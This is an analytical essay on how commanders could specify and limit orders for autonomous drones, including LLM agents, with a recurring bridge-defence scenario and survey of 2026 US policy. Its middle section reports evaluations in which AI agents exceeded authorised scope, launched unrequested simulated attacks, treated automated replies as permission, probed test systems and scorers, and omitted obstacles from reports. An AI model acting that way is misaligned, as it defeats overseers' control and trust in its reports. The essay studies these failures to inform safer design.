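Suppose it is the third hour and a column is about to cross the bridge. The drones can stop it only with a strike that will bring the bridge down. The staff have had the drones estimate what the commander would want, rather than forbidding such a strike outright. The drones estimate a probability of 0.8 that she would now accept losing the bridge, in which case the strike is worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 that she still needs it, perhaps to get her own troops back across, in which case the strike is worth −30.

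| | She would accept the loss (0.8) | She needs the bridge (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Asking is worth 6 points more than striking at once. The theorem gives the same figure, the smaller of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 30 = 6. So the drones should ask unless the delay would lose more than 6 points. If each minute of waiting loses 1 point, they should ask if they expect an answer within six minutes.

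Asking can be worthwhile even if she sometimes gives the wrong answer. If her answer is wrong with probability *e*, whichever answer is right, asking is worth 8 − 14*e*, which is 6.6 at a 10 per cent error rate. But the table assumes that she knows what she wants, and she may never have considered this choice. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, asking is worth only 1, which is less than striking without asking. If she needs ten minutes to decide, those minutes also count as delay.

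When the link fails, the drones can no longer ask her. Striking is worth 2 on average and holding fire is worth 0, so the same calculation now favours striking, despite a one-in-five chance of destroying a bridge that she needed. Over four missions with these odds, the chance of destroying at least one such bridge is 59 per cent. Uncertainty made the drones defer to her while the radio worked, but once it fails, a drone that maximises the average strikes just as it would if it were certain that she did not need the bridge.

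The answer also depends heavily on a guess about how bad it would be to lose a bridge she needed. If that loss were valued at −41 instead of −30, the drones should hold fire. Hardly anyone could say the evening before which number was right, and Payne argues that she may learn how much the bridge matters to her only when she is about to lose it.

The staff could replace the average with a more cautious rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used one in their work on inverse reward design, where the robot chose the plan with the best worst case. The worst case here is −30 for striking and 0 for holding fire, so the drones would hold fire.

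However, this rule depends on which option the staff score as zero. Suppose they choose striking. Holding fire then scores −10 if she would have accepted the loss and +30 if she needed the bridge. Her preferences are unchanged, but the worst case is now −10 for holding fire and 0 for striking, so the drones strike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about this and tried several reference points. If the starting position counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Comparing each plan with the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best in their tests, but they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

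An enemy can exploit whichever default the staff choose for drones that lose contact. If the drones hold fire, he will jam the radio before sending his tanks across the bridge. If they strike and he wants the bridge destroyed, he can jam the radio, send a few tanks up the ramp and let the drones destroy it for him.

### Signing the decision beforehand

The commander could instead make the choice before launch. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) bases this idea on advance care directives, in which people state which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. An advance control directive would record the commander's choices for a machine that may be out of contact, and the commander who signs it would be responsible for what the machine does under it.

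Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the directive. It would describe the machine, the conditions it can operate in, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. It would record the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records investigators will need.

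Most of the work happens before anyone signs the directive. The commander rehearses in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They slow down fast decisions so that she can think through each one, and speed up slow missions to keep her attention. During the mission, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions authorised for the ones that match.

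In a rehearsal of the bridge mission, the staff would show the commander a simulated column on the ramp, with the radio dead, and ask whether the drones may destroy the bridge. She might allow it only if at least ten tanks are on the ramp and headquarters has been out of contact for fifteen minutes. The drones would then not have to estimate what she wants. Rehearsal also makes her decide on a preference that she might otherwise have formed too late, and gives her a chance to mention the relief force that nobody had written down.

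She still has to foresee a lot. The ten-tank rule helps only if a large column is what would change her mind. If she would also give up the bridge on learning that the enemy had chemical shells, somebody has to think of that possibility in advance. She also has to predict her own reactions, and she may not learn from pressing a key in a simulator how she will feel when the tanks are real. Devitt adds that a patient's directive carries less weight if the patient was badly informed. Similarly, her signature means little if nobody told her that a field hospital depends on the bridge.

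Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives in medicine have a discouraging record. They have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much evidence suggests that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Conditions change quickly near the end of life, and earlier conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Even so, the person reading a directive, often a relative, can object that the patient would never have wanted this. Devitt notes that a machine cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from it. However, a machine has the advantage that people can restrict it to the few functions they are able to plan for.

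Devitt and Payne also seem to trust the commander's judgement at different times. Devitt favours what she decides before the operation, when she has slept, consulted a lawyer and worked through the options. Payne's argument gives more authority to what she decides as she watches the column arrive, when she knows things she could only imagine earlier. She may also be frightened and exhausted by then, so her later choice is not always better. She can overrule the instructions she signed only until the radio fails.

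### Payne's three rules

Payne's *I, Warbot* proposes three rules for such machines, and the War on the Rocks review reproduces them. A warbot should kill only those its commander wants it to kill, as humanely as possible. It should "understand my intentions, and work creatively to achieve them". It should also protect the people on its own side, even by sacrificing itself, but not at the expense of the mission.

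Each rule refers to something the commander may not have decided. The third requires the commander to rank lives against the mission, which generals find difficult. McChrystal told Stars and Stripes that his responsibilities to his troops and to the mission "sometimes seem in opposition", although he thought they aligned when he took a wider view.

The second rule has its own tension. A warbot should check with the commander to be sure that it has understood her intentions, and the more unusual its plan, the more reason it has to check. But to work creatively, it must be free to adapt without asking permission each time. The review reports that Payne acknowledges this tension.

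In their study of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little uncertainty about its goal is hard to correct, while one with too much is ineffective. They also found that making a robot more willing to wait reduces its usefulness more sharply when it has more actions to choose from. Deference therefore reduces usefulness most in creative machines, which have many possible actions and also most need to defer.

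The staff might try dividing the rule, so that the drones can choose any method but only the commander decides what she is prepared to lose. The drones could then find that disabling the leading tank on the embankment blocks the whole column, but they could not destroy the bridge without her consent. They could still circle above the market, because circling is only a method, even though she would lose something she hadn't thought to list.

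## Orders given in ordinary language to language models

Nobody has to explain to a soldier why a drone should not hide above a crowded market, and nobody may have to explain it to a large language model either. Developers train such a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, including field manuals, news reports and war-crimes judgments, and then to follow instructions. If a language model controlled the drones, the staff could give it the commander's order as she wrote it, and that paragraph of English would be the specification.

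*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes military systems of this kind. The model receives a goal in ordinary language, builds a picture of the situation, plans several steps ahead and uses tools, which at the bridge would include the cameras, the autopilot and the missiles. It plans again as results come in. Engineers call a language model that works this way an agent.

### Background that nobody listed

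A current model would very probably get most of the sergeant's list right if asked, so the staff would not have to think of each case and write a condition for it.

But nobody will be asking at the bridge, and a model may leave out relevant information that it could supply if asked. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which Army strategists used a system based on the language model GPT-4o to help them propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers or the model's output, although the model could certainly have explained why Taiwan mattered. In another game that month, the same system proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources. The players noticed after thirty minutes, and one still defended the plan because "The machine said it was okay."

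Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence, which they call anecdotal, is too thin to support their conclusion that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. GPT-4o was already more than a year old, and the students had left out Taiwan too. The games do suggest that a model can miss the same things as the people who write its instructions, which is a problem if the staff rely on it to fill the gaps in their order.

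The staff can also no longer inspect the specification. With condition 1, they could describe any vehicle and work out on paper what the drones would do, which revealed the ambulance fault. A language model's interpretation of "attempting to cross" depends on billions of learned numbers in which nobody can look up the definition, so the staff can only give the model orders and watch what it does.

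A model's interpretation of an order may also change during the mission. Sahoo points out that an agent can reinterpret an instruction at each step of its reasoning before it acts. "Stop the tanks crossing" might become "keep armour off the far bank", which usefully covers a floating bridge downstream, and then "destroy the armour", which also covers armour that isn't trying to cross.

An enemy can encourage such changes with false intelligence, fake sensor signals or text planted where the model will read it. If a drone stops firing when the radio announces a ceasefire, as the sergeant would, a false announcement can stop it too. Neither a true nor a false announcement would affect Condition 1.

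As a compromise, the model could turn the order into explicit conditions the evening before, and the staff could then check them. The model might add the rule about ambulances that the staff forgot. But if the drones flew with only those conditions, they would have no background knowledge to use when something new happened.

### Understanding an order and keeping to it

Clearer wording helps when a soldier might misread an order, but it may do nothing about a soldier who fully understands the order and disobeys. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar distinction in The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, saying that a model can become very good at achieving a goal and still go against what the person intended.

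The most useful evidence from 2026 comes from computer security and is about authorised scope, meaning the targets, places and methods that an order permits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asks agents to find a hidden string of letters in a simulated network, under rules that limit what they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside this scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal. Every model that AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rates may be higher, because AISI counted with an automated monitor that can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the details of training matter as well as ability.

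Some of these agents had evidently understood the rules. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Questioning the models afterwards was not a reliable check, since they did not always admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. When a set-up error made one test impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's testing systems. The drones could also face an impossible task, for instance when a tank has reached the span and they can't stop it without damaging the bridge.

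In other cases the instructions were part of the problem. OpenAI reports that the written task for one series of AISI tests named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. AISI also gave the agents internet access to download tools, but did not say what else they could use it for. GPT-5.6 Sol then took two actions that AISI had not authorised, and AISI thinks the omission may have contributed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four incidents in tests whose instructions described a simulation without internet access, although a set-up error had left Claude online. An agent that relied on those instructions could attack real computers while staying within its scope as it understood it.

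Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a more worrying result, which AISI reported in September. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. All the attacks were simulated, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets elsewhere.

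Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In the off-switch game, a robot gains by asking because it learns from the answer what the person wants, but it can't learn this from an automatic reply. At the bridge, the message system at headquarters might acknowledge a drone's question while the commander is busy, and the drone should treat that acknowledgement as no answer.

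OpenAI had said when it released Astra that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's and AISI's findings could both be right, because an ordinary coding task may seldom give an agent a reason to go out of scope, whereas AISI used information from earlier incidents to look for misbehaviour. Most rehearsals at the bridge would probably resemble the coding tasks, with long stretches in which the drones could do their job without crossing any limit.

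In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and reporting on its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when its agents left a test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. In August the evaluation organisation METR reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked, much as Eurisko's useless rule had found a way to raise its own score.

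OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety findings that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The omissions alone are a serious fault for a commander who depends on the drones' reports.

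### From computer networks to weapons

These results show that a capable agent may break a written limit when that helps it reach its goal, which is a good reason not to rely on wording alone to restrain a weapon. But the rates don't apply to weapons, because AISI tested general-purpose models with their safeguards off, on tasks that consisted of attacks. A drone has far fewer possible actions than an agent with a simulated internet to explore, and it can reach a distant target only by flying there or firing a missile at it.

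It isn't clear whether the tests make the models look better or worse than they are. AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation. It might have broken more rules because nothing real was at stake, or fewer because the signs pointed to a test. After thousands of rehearsals, a drone's model might also treat the real bridge as another simulation.

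A weapon that went out of scope in 6.3 per cent of missions would still have about an even chance of completing ten rehearsals without doing so. Training the fault away may also make the weapon less persistent. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the out-of-scope behaviour in its own tests to an agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice that OpenAI faced between making a model more persistent and ensuring that it did nothing unauthorised. The commander wants persistence too, because drones that give up when they meet a smokescreen will let the tanks through.

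A later AISI result concerns ability more than obedience. In December, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI cautioned that the network had no human defenders and that a set-up error had given the models an easier way in than it intended. Evaluators have made similar errors in other tests, setting one agent an impossible task and telling another that it was offline when it wasn't. They were experts and were not under fire, so staff officers who write an order overnight should expect to make similar mistakes.

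### Unlawful orders

An agent can stay within its orders and still break the law if the orders are unlawful or it applies a lawful order to the wrong target. Browne and Bailey cover part of this problem under "alignment", which they define as a match between a system's goals and behaviour and the commander's intent, ethical limits and rules of engagement. One of their examples is a loitering munition that must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation. Testers would run it through many scenarios, and it would fail if it ever took or recommended a forbidden action.

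Testers would also have to check whether a language model applies the law, because an exam on the Geneva Conventions would test only whether it knows the law. A model might recite the rule on medical vehicles correctly but fail to recognise a muddy ambulance as one. It might also recognise the ambulance and fire anyway, as some of AISI's agents broke rules that they had mentioned in their own reasoning.

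Testers should check separately whether a model refuses the right orders. If a tired officer types "hit everything on that road, ambulances included", the drones should refuse, as a soldier should. But a model that refuses anything resembling a war crime might also refuse to fire at a tank parked beside a church, even though that attack can be lawful. Testers therefore need pairs of orders that look alike but differ in legality, and they should count both unnecessary refusals and unlawful orders obeyed.

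Sahoo's proposals could make refusal harder. When an operator explicitly overrides an agent's assessment, the agent must defer, whatever its own evidence, unless deferring would violate a hard-coded safety constraint. If the officer insists that the vehicle is not an ambulance, the drones must accept that. The rule is meant to stop an agent from ignoring corrections because it trusts its own evidence more. But it also makes refusing an unlawful order depend on constraints written in advance, and Sahoo leaves open how to build the law of war into the framework.

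### The Interpretive Alignment Score

Sahoo proposes an Interpretive Alignment Score (IAS) to test whether an agent understands its orders. A panel of military operators writes instructions like those the agent will receive, such as a change of surveillance area, permission to engage or an order to abort. They use the words they would use in practice, and separately record exactly what they mean. A red team, which plays the enemy, then invents misleading circumstances for each instruction, such as a false intelligence report.

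The agent receives every instruction in both honest and misleading circumstances. Evaluators work out how it interpreted each one from its actions and, where possible, its written reasoning, and compare this with the panel's record. For *N* instructions, the score is:

> IAS = 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*

Each *d* is the distance between an instruction's intended meaning and the agent's interpretation of it, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete divergence). The agency that buys the system sets a minimum score, and an agent that scores below it does not go into service. Sahoo would also show commanders the score during a mission and alert them if it falls below 0.7.

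This is a clear improvement on asking the agent whether it has understood. But an average can hide a dangerous error. An agent that interprets 19 of 20 instructions perfectly but takes "abort" to mean "attack" scores 0.95, the same as the drones at the start of Sahoo's hypothetical mission. It could completely misread six of the 20 without setting off the alert. Elsewhere, Sahoo combines six measures by taking the lowest, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. The same principle suggests setting a minimum score for each important instruction as well as for the average.

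The score also does not distinguish misunderstanding from disobedience, because evaluators infer what an agent understood largely from its actions. An agent that understood "stay out of the village" and went in anyway would get the same mark as one that misunderstood. Sahoo measures corrections separately, dividing the change in the agent's behaviour by the change the operator wanted. In the invented mission, a drone acknowledges an order to ignore a false target but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.4. Sahoo would require at least 0.6 for a correction of that size. This measure also does not show why the drone failed to comply fully.

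A larger difficulty is testing whether the instructions can cover situations the operators did not foresee. For each test, the panel has to record precisely what the instruction means in that situation. If it could do that for every situation, the staff could write constraints instead and would hardly need a language model. The test therefore always covers only a sample of situations, drawn from those the panel thought of. The red team adds others, but it looks for ways to deceive the agent, so it may miss cases that involve no deception, such as a tank company that sincerely changes sides.

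Testers could also use real orders from past operations that went wrong in ways the people who gave them had not expected. Testers would know the right response in hindsight, although the cases may be in the model's training data. A high score on a wide sample of orders would be evidence that the model will interpret new orders well, as it is for a trainee officer. The evidence would be weaker for a new model, because armies have seen how thousands of trainees who passed went on to behave and have no such experience with the model.

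### One order read two ways

Suppose the commander writes: *Stop enemy armoured vehicles crossing the bridge before noon. Keep the bridge standing and do not harm civilians.*

The drones might treat this as an order to guard a place, and wait over the approach road to fire at any armour that came to cross. Or they might treat it as an order to bring about a result by noon. If enemy tanks were parked in the village three kilometres back, the drones could then destroy them there at dawn, so that those tanks would never cross and no missile would land near the bridge.

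| Situation | Guard the bridge | Bring about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tank on the approach road, clear of the span | Fire | Fire |
| Tank on the span | Hold | Hold |
| Tank parked in the village, no civilians in sight | Watch | Fire |
| Tank driving away from the river | Let it go | Fire, since it could return before noon |

Both interpretations fit every word of the order. The sergeant assumed the first, and the staff adopted it, perhaps without noticing, when they wrote "within 500 metres" into their definition for condition 1. The commander might prefer the second because it protects the bridge better, or she might be appalled by it because an attack on the village could start a much larger battle than she wanted.

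A panel that tested only the first two situations would give both interpretations a perfect score, since the drones would do the same thing either way. The difference would appear only if somebody thought of putting a tank in the village. Even then, the result would depend on how the testers measured distance in meaning, which Sahoo also leaves open. A measure based on wording would put the two interpretations much closer together than one based on what happens to the village.

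Once somebody has noticed the problem, the staff can add a sentence: *attack only vehicles within 500 metres of the ramp*. A language model would probably understand this easily, but AISI's results give reason to doubt that it would always comply. The staff would not have to rely on the model for this limit, because software outside it can measure the distance and block any shot beyond 500 metres.

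## Limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act

With enough limits that separate software can enforce, such as the 500-metre rule, the staff need a specification that covers only what can happen within 500 metres of one bridge, rather than everything that might happen in a war. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states restrict autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration, scale of use and the presence of civilians, and that someone who can switch them off in time supervise them.

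Each of these limits also prevents some attacks that the commander would have wanted.

### Targets and ground

The staff can restrict the drones to attacking tanks and other armoured fighting vehicles. This removes the hardest prediction in the mission, which is identifying fighters in ordinary traffic. The detector used for that task would have flagged 49 harmless vehicles in six hours. Under the restriction, the drones will not attack those vehicles unless they mistake one for a tank. But they also will not attack any of the 20 vehicles with fighters inside, or any soldiers who arrive on foot with explosives. The restriction does not protect the armoured ambulance or a family sheltering behind a tank, since in both cases the drones are aiming at a type of target they are allowed to attack.

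Limiting the area where the weapon may act mainly reduces the number of unforeseen situations. A circle with a radius of 500 metres covers about 0.8 square kilometres, and one with a radius of five kilometres covers 100 times as much. The LOCAAS munition was designed to search an area about 200 times the size of the smaller circle. The staff can study photographs of the smaller circle the evening before, find out which building is the field hospital and see where the farm tracks join the road. The boundary also prevents the weapon from pursuing its goal in some unexpected ways, such as destroying the tanks parked in the village outside it.

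However, a limit on where the drones may fire does not restrict where they fly, so they could still circle above the market. The staff could forbid that airspace if they thought of it. Listing the airspace the drones may use would be safer, because everywhere else would be forbidden, including places nobody had considered. But the drones would then have less room to dodge, and an enemy gunner who worked out the permitted route would know where to aim.

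The enemy can also avoid the drones by working outside the boundary. A floating bridge 400 metres downstream would be inside the circle, so he will build it at 600 metres. He may even be able to shift the circle by feeding the drones false satellite-navigation signals.

The most serious drawback of a small area is that it leaves little time to check what is approaching. A tank crosses the last 500 metres in about a minute. The staff can avoid most of this problem by setting two boundaries, so that the drones may watch and report from five kilometres away but fire only inside the small circle.

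### Hours, strikes and bystanders

A time limit is most useful against changing goals. Suppose that about once a day, on average, something happens that would make the commander withdraw or rewrite her order, such as a ceasefire, a defection or a change of mind. If these events occur at random, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is:

> 1 − e^(−*t*/24)

This gives a 22 per cent chance that something changes over six hours and a 4 per cent chance over one. The staff could give the drones permission to fire for one hour at a time and renew it by radio. The chance of a change during the morning is still 22 per cent, but the drones never act for more than an hour on an order that nobody has confirmed. The enemy can exploit this by jamming the radio just after six o'clock and waiting for the permission to expire at seven.

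Limiting the number of strikes can stop the drones from repeating a mistake, though it does not make the first one less likely. Suppose the drones have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong about a whole company of twelve tanks, perhaps because it has changed sides. If they are wrong, they will fire at all twelve, so the average number of wrongful strikes is 0.12. If they must stop after two strikes until somebody checks the results, the average falls to 0.02, provided that person notices the mistake. The pause would help much less if each tank carried a separate 1 per cent risk, because getting two strikes right would not make the third more likely to be right. The pause is worth having because all four drones run the same software, so one mistake will probably be followed by others like it.

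The two-strike limit also helps when the drones' scoring rule is badly written. Drones that kept breaking the same tank's track to earn points would have to stop after the second strike. But an enemy could use up both strikes with two plywood decoys, then send the real column across while headquarters was still looking at the pictures.

Keeping the drones away from civilians would help with several failures, because it would exclude most of the people whose behaviour is hard to predict and most of what a short score leaves out. The staff's condition 2 already forbids shots with a civilian inside the harm radius, but on a busy road it would often stop the drones from firing. The 980 harmless vehicles pass on average once every 22 seconds. If they arrive at random, the chance that none passes during a missile's 20-second flight is only about 40 per cent. The enemy can lower that chance further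 by driving his tanks among buses.

Alternatively, the commander could close the road for the morning, which would make it a little more like the ocean floor where the CAPTOR mine was laid. But refugees may need the bridge to escape the fighting, and some people will not hear about the closure or will ignore it, though they remain civilians. The staff would also need patrols or cameras to confirm that the road was empty, since drones that cannot recognise a family under a mattress will show the road as empty even when the family is there.

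### A person who can abort

Supervision could help with every failure, because a person watching the drones can notice things that the written rules leave out. It works only if she has a connection to the drones, enough time and a display she can understand. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four, and neither caught the error in time.

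At the bridge, the time the operator has to check targets depends on when the drones request her approval. Suppose she needs 40 seconds to look at a tank, decide and send her answer. If the drones request approval only when four tanks enter the small circle close together, she can check one before it reaches the span. If they do so when the column is five kilometres away, she has ten minutes, enough for 15 checks. But a bus may pull alongside or a crew may surrender during those ten minutes, so she should be able to withdraw her approval until the missile lands, if the missile's design allows that.

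She also needs to know what the drones will do if she says nothing. If they fire unless she objects, jamming keeps her from stopping them, but they can still fire. If they fire only with her approval, jamming keeps them from firing. Hourly permission is a compromise between the two.

How often operators overrule a weapon is poor evidence of how well they supervise it. An operator who never objects may have an excellent machine or may be approving whatever it proposes. The safety pilots in the X-62A duels never overruled the AI, but the Patriot crew did not overrule their computer either. Armed forces could learn more by planting errors in exercises and counting how many of them operators stop, and how many correct shots they stop by mistake.

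Suppose such an exercise shows that an operator stops three-quarters of the wrong shots and 5 per cent of the right ones. Applied to the two detectors described earlier, her decisions would change the average results as follows:

| | No operator | With an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Road: harmless vehicles hit | 49 | 12 |
| Road: hostile vehicles stopped | 19 | 18 |
| Ship: harmless objects hit | 0.25 | 0.06 |
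| Ship: missiles stopped | 19 | 18 |

On the road, the operator spares 37 harmless vehicles and lets one more hostile vehicle through. On the ship, she lets through one more missile, which might sink the ship, and spares a harmless object in about one battle in five. The calculation even assumes that she has as much time on the ship as on the road. Supervision is therefore most valuable where the machine is often wrong and events are slow. The argument that war has become too fast for human approval is strong for missile defence, but it does not justify removing the operator from a mission in which she can see the column coming for ten minutes.

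### What gets through at the bridge

Suppose the staff adopt all these limits. The drones may attack only armour, only inside the small circle and only when they detect no civilians nearby. They need fresh permission every hour and a review after every two strikes. The limits then affect some of the earlier problems like this:

| Situation | Limit that helps most | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
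| Enemy tanks are parked in the village | Area | They survive and can attack later |
| A ceasefire starts at 10:05, just after the enemy has jammed the radio | Duration | The drones may break it until 11:00 |
| An enemy tank company changes sides while the radio is jammed | Strikes | The drones destroy two of its tanks |
| Mud hides the red cross on an armoured ambulance | Supervision, if the radio works | The drones destroy it if nobody notices |
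| Soldiers on foot put explosives under the bridge | None | The commander loses the bridge |

The limits reduce the harm these mistakes do. They also give the enemy a much better chance, because once he understands them he can jam the radio, use up the two strikes with decoys and drive across. The commander can probably rely on the drones to delay a column that is in a hurry. If she needs the bridge for six hours, she should also send a sergeant with a missile launcher.

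### Directive 3000.09

The United States already requires some of these limits in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a 2012 version. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. The directive leaves the size of the area and the length of time to the people who design and use the weapon.

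It also does not require a person to approve each shot. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could exercise that judgement before launch. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, again before fielding, and again if the software, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Had such a rule applied then, it would probably have required a new review when Patriot moved from the edge of space to crowded airspace. The department also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", its term for something close to unexpected solutions, and to show that engineers can reprogram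 the system quickly. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against objects such as missiles when an attack is urgent or overwhelming. Operators have the least time to intervene in such attacks, so the exemption makes sense mainly because the targets and the situation are so limited. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles against equipment. This partly answers the old question of whether a drone under fire may defend itself. The directive does not cover mines at all, so it would not apply to CAPTOR.

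If the bridge commander were American, her staff would have to read the directive's definitions carefully. A semi-autonomous weapon, which is also exempt from senior review, may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. Drones set to attack any enemy armour at the bridge are therefore autonomous. If an operator instead selects the column while it is five kilometres away, the same drones and missiles count as semi-autonomous for that attack, and they are exempt from senior review if nobody intends to use them in any other way.

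Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how people use them. This makes their classification easy to change, and an inspector could not detect the change by examining the weapon.

### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers. It also requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor them and take corrective action. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has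 issued the update, so the details of the 2023 text may be out of date.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline a week after the order, in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that a host country might respond to such an incident by restricting American bases or flights, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one. Incidents caused this way are a worse problem than accidents, because an enemy who wants the drones to hit a bus will keep looking for a situation in which they do.

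Military leaders have also expressed some caution. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people must be confident it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

In April, the Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future says that people currently initiate actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying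 the law of war and the rules of engagement.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This claim is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot, unless the official did not count their software as AI. The doctrine describes what may come and does not authorise any particular weapon.

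Developers may not follow existing guidance carefully. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons. But the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because monitoring is how staff would discover that the enemy had started to disguise tanks as sheds.

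Congress has considered making the limits law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or stop an attack, and records of how the weapon chose its targets. The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would help future staff as much as any limit. Liang reports that the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and that the Senate text's prospects were uncertain. The office that would oversee testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

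Hegseth wants to create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets out plans to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent reports that creating the command requires legislation. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president could create it under existing law, although its special budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. Support for the command in the defence bill looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

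The planned command's approved mission includes rapidly building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. If the number of drones grows faster than the number of operators, each operator will have less time per target. An operator who needs 40 seconds per check can handle 90 an hour, whether the requests come from four drones or 400.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the review conference of November 2026, an expert group reached consensus on a list of "elements for an instrument" but left open whether the instrument would be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Campaigners wanted the conference to use these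 elements as the basis for a treaty, negotiated within a year, that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

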